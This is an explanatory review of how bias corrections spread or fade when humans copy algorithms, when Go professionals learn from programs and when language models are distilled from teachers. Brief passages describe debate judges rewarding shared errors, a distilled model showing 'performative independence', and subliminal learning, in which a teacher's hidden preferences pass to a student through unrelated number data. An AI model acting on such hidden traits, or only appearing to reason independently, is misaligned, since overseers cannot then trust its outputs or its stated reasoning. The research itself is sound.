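A critic in debate training could object that an anchoring number is irrelevant, but the judge may have seen the number too and been biased by it. The critic would then earn little reward for the objection, and the generator would earn more for an estimate near the number. Developers could remove this incentive by hiding the number from the judge, but only if they already knew it was irrelevant.

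Voting therefore can't correct an error that most of the models share, and deliberation can correct it only if the models recognise a good argument from a minority. Debate training depends on the judge. If the judge is a person, or a model that has inherited human biases, training can still reward human mistakes, because a debater is not rewarded for exposing an error that the judge also makes.

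## Do corrected solutions survive when the next learner copies them?

In the two-rule illustration, most learners were wrong again one generation after the check was removed. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022) looked for a similar relapse in people. The researchers introduced solutions from an algorithm that lacked a common human bias, then followed what happened as people copied one another.

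### A gain that faded after one or two people

The 177 participants saw a network of six points joined by arrows. Each move along an arrow won or lost points (−100, −20, 20 or 140), and the aim was to find the eight moves with the highest total. People tend to stop considering a path once it includes a large loss, even if bigger gains follow. The researchers described this habit with a formula for how a player values a move:

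value = points for the move + (1 − γ) × value of the best continuation

Here γ is how heavily the player discounts what comes later. In a pilot study, people's γ was about 0.45 after a loss of 100 and 0.20 after any other move. The algorithm had the opposite bias, with a γ of 0.05 after a large loss and 0.50 otherwise.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one path starts with a loss of 100 points followed by moves worth 200, and another starts with a gain of 20 followed by moves worth 50. The first path is better because it totals 100 points, while the second totals 70. But a typical person values the first path at −100 + 0.55 × 200 = 10 and the second at 20 + 0.80 × 50 = 60, and so chooses the second. The algorithm values them at 90 and 45, and so chooses the first.

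For each of 800 networks, the researchers ran two chains of eight players. Each player watched the previous player's moves, saw the score, and had 15 seconds to enter a path. In one of the two chains, the algorithm was the second player. On networks where the human habit lowers scores, the person right after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than expected for that chain without the algorithm. The next person gained about 13 points, which could be chance, and later players gained nothing.

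People copied high-scoring solutions more than low-scoring ones, but at equal scores they copied about 17% fewer moves from the algorithm than from another person. They did not know which solutions came from the algorithm, so distrust of machines can't explain the difference. In the all-human chains, people also copied less from solutions with more large losses, which suggests a content bias against the moves that made the algorithm useful.

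Less faithful copying made the gain fade faster, but it was not the only cause. In Brinkmann and colleagues' simulation, the gain also faded, though more slowly, among learners who judged solutions only by their score. Learners sometimes replaced the solution they saw with their own attempt, which gradually brought the chain back to their usual level, much as Griffiths and Kalish's chains return to the prior. The gain lasted only when algorithms kept appearing throughout the chain.

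### Learners who could choose whom to copy

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a more lasting effect in a later experiment with 1,155 people. Players made ten moves through larger networks and could see only the moves available next. Taking three early losses of 50 points gave them access to moves worth 400 each, for a total of up to 2,650 points (7 × 400 − 3 × 50). Players who avoided losses could earn at most 2,000. A program that learned by trial and error on 1,000 practice networks at first avoided losses too, but found the better strategy within about five minutes.

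The experiment had 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the groups, three of the eight players in the first generation were programs, and all later players were human. Only one of the 600 people in the all-human groups discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In all 15 mixed groups, at least one person learned it from the programs. Nine of these groups kept it to the end, and the other six lost it.

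People in the mixed groups scored about 405 points more than those in the all-human groups in the first generation of learners, but this advantage shrank to about 229 points by the last. In each of these generations, between 30% and 50% of people in the mixed groups wrote that they deliberately accepted losses, so a large share of them understood the strategy.

Players in the 2022 experiment also saw the previous player's score, so visible scores alone can't explain the different outcome. But those players saw only one solution, to a network they would play once. In the 2026 experiment, learners saw the average scores of five people or programs and chose one to learn from. They watched that player solve four networks, repeated the moves, and then tried each network themselves. Since every network was new, they had to learn a general strategy rather than a list of moves. The strategy was also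 clearly better than the usual human one, whereas the researchers had tuned the 2022 algorithm to play about as well as a person.

Being able to choose whom to learn from made a large difference. About 87% of learners picked the highest scorer they were shown, and 90% of the first generation of learners picked a program, compared with the 37.5% expected from random choice. Suppose that only one player in eight knows the strategy, and that half (an invented figure) of those who study it learn it. If eight learners each see five players and choose the best, an average of 8 × 5/8 × 1/2 = 2.5 of them will learn the strategy. If they choose at random, the average is 8 × 1/8 × 1/2 = 0.5, and the strategy will probably die out.

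*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same study, reports simulations of both kinds of learner. The programs had a lasting effect only when learners copied the best scorer. *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations* reports a similar benefit for human discoveries. Over 12 generations, 3,450 people passed on methods for sorting an unknown sequence of numbers, and choosing whom to learn from preserved rare but exceptionally good methods.

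In the 2026 paper's simulations, good strategies did not last when rewards were noisy or when learners were poor at telling good performers from bad ones. Few everyday judgements are scored, and learners may well have trouble telling who is better when the errors are small misjudgements of probability. A strategy must also be simple enough to pass on. In pilot experiments, people could not learn or transmit strategies that required long, precise sequences of moves.

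### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Go players do get a clear result at the end of each game, and they have had strong programs to learn from for years. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used KataGo to judge 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. They scored each move as follows:

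quality = 100% − (chance of winning after KataGo's move − chance of winning after the player's move)

If KataGo's preferred move gives a 52% chance of winning and the player's gives 49%, the player's move scores 97%.

The quality of human Go moves changed little for 66 years, then rose after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and other strong programs followed. Players also began departing from known sequences earlier in the game. Before 2016, the first new move in a game was on average 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves. Afterwards, new moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which nearly closed the gap.

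Memorising the programs' moves can't explain all of this improvement. About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21 nearly every game had reached a sequence not found in any earlier recorded game. Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues conclude in *Machine culture* that players built on the programs' discoveries and developed moves unlike those of AlphaGo or earlier professionals.

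There was no comparison group of professionals without access to programs, so other changes in the game could have contributed. KataGo may also rate moves in its own style too highly, and its failure to recognise ring attacks shows that its evaluations are sometimes wrong. Most importantly, professionals still train with the programs regularly, like the simulated learners who kept encountering algorithms, so their improvement does not show that the new ideas would survive if people learned only by copying each other.

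### Passing a correction from model to model

In distillation, developers train a small model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The student learns by imitation, so it can acquire a correction only if the teacher's outputs reflect it.

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with confirmation bias in *Failing to Falsify*. In their task, a player sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, such as 2, 4 and 6, and tries to discover the rule by proposing other triples. Someone who guesses "even numbers rising by two" may test only triples such as 8, 10 and 12, and never find out that any increasing numbers would do. The researchers divided the number of proposed triples that did not fit the player's current guess by the number that did. A higher ratio means less confirmation bias, at least when the hidden rule is broader than the guess, as it usually was here.

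They then told models to "think in opposites" by picking a property of the last triple and testing a triple with the opposite property. Finally, they finetuned student models on the tests produced under this instruction, without the instruction in the students' prompts.

| Model | Rules discovered | Ratio of contradicting to fitting tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B with the instruction | 36% | 0.35 |
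| Qwen3-8B finetuned on its own instructed tests | 35% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B finetuned on Qwen3-32B's ordinary tests | 44% | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B finetuned on Qwen3-32B's instructed tests | 59% | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41% | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-32B with the instruction | 61% | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-32B finetuned on its own instructed tests | 64% | 0.33 |

The two students of Qwen3-32B give the cleanest comparison, because only the instruction to the teacher differed. The student that learned from the instructed teacher's tests discovered more rules and tried harder to disprove its guesses. Imitation can therefore pass on resistance to a bias, at least on the task the examples cover.

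Transfer to other tasks was less reliable. In a game about which objects switch on a machine, the finetuned Qwen3-32B succeeded 77% of the time, up from 57%, though the instruction itself raised success to 86%. The Qwen3-8B finetuned on its own instructed tests improved only from 32% to 34%, which could be chance. But when told its answers to AIME 2025 competition mathematics problems were wrong and allowed up to five retries, the same small student solved 60% of them, compared with 33% for the original. Jhaveri and colleagues did not train a second student on the first one's answers, the step at which the gain began to fade among people.

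### When the student copies the style

The finetuned model talked about thinking independently but rarely showed its working, which Wang and colleagues call "performative independence". Confirmation bias in the number task may be easier to correct by imitation, because the good habit is a visible action. A student that proposes the kind of triple its teacher would propose is already testing its guess.

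Models trained on a reasoning model's output copy some of its traits better than others. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, studied six student models trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. R1 writes more on problems that take people longer, with an average correlation of 0.64 between the length of its reasoning and people's response times. The correlation was only 0.34 for the students, compared with 0.53 for similar models without this training. The students also used about 2.4 times as many tokens per correct answer as those models.

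Hu and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how the models learned. Training rewarded R1's long reasoning when it led to right answers, whereas imitation gives equal weight to every token, useful or not. Still, the students learned some of R1's ability, though not its way of matching effort to difficulty. Their average accuracy was 90.0%, compared with 85.7% for the models without this training, and the gain was largest on syllogisms.

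Imitation can also remove a useful habit that the student already had. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B backtracked (reconsidered an earlier step) 11.9 times per 1,000 tokens before finetuning. After finetuning on 40,000 examples from a larger model, Kimi K3, it backtracked 0.27 times per 1,000 tokens, close to the 0.23 in the examples. Further training on its own answers barely changed this rate. Kimi K3 may have had little reason to backtrack because it could see each reaction's recorded product when it wrote the examples. If a model avoids a bias by rechecking its first answer, training it on solutions that rarely backtrack could bring the bias back.

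The same teacher can affect students differently. In Knipper and colleagues' tests, learning from R1 reduced bias more reliably in a Qwen model than in a Llama model.

### Faults that come with the answers

A student may also acquire its teacher's faults. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports that stereotyping rose substantially in models distilled from a reasoning teacher. The distilled models also declined to answer only about 8% of questions about events after their training data ended, a sign of the overconfidence that Tu and colleagues found in models finetuned on reasoning. They did leak less private information than ordinary instruction-tuned models. The increased stereotyping may not have come from the teacher, since the training could have weakened the student's earlier safeguards.

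Removing visibly biased answers from the training data might not stop the next model from inheriting the bias. In 2025, Cloud and others reported that a student model could pick up a teacher model's traits from unrelated data the teacher had generated, an effect they called subliminal learning. They prompted a teacher to love a certain animal, had it continue lists of numbers, and deleted everything except the numbers. A student finetuned on these lists sometimes came to favour the same animal.

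Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that this effect is fragile. LoRA finetunes a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. With a medium-sized set, a Qwen student whose teacher favoured wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals, up from 8.9%. When the researchers removed the standard opening instruction that the student had seen in training, the figure was only 12.9%. The effect was weaker with much smaller or larger sets of added weights, and it disappeared when they finetuned the whole model.

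Cloud and others had also found the effect in OpenAI models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its finetuning service works, so Nief and colleagues could not check whether the same explanation applies. Their experiments covered preferences for animals, trees and bands, and it is unknown whether anchoring or framing could spread this way.
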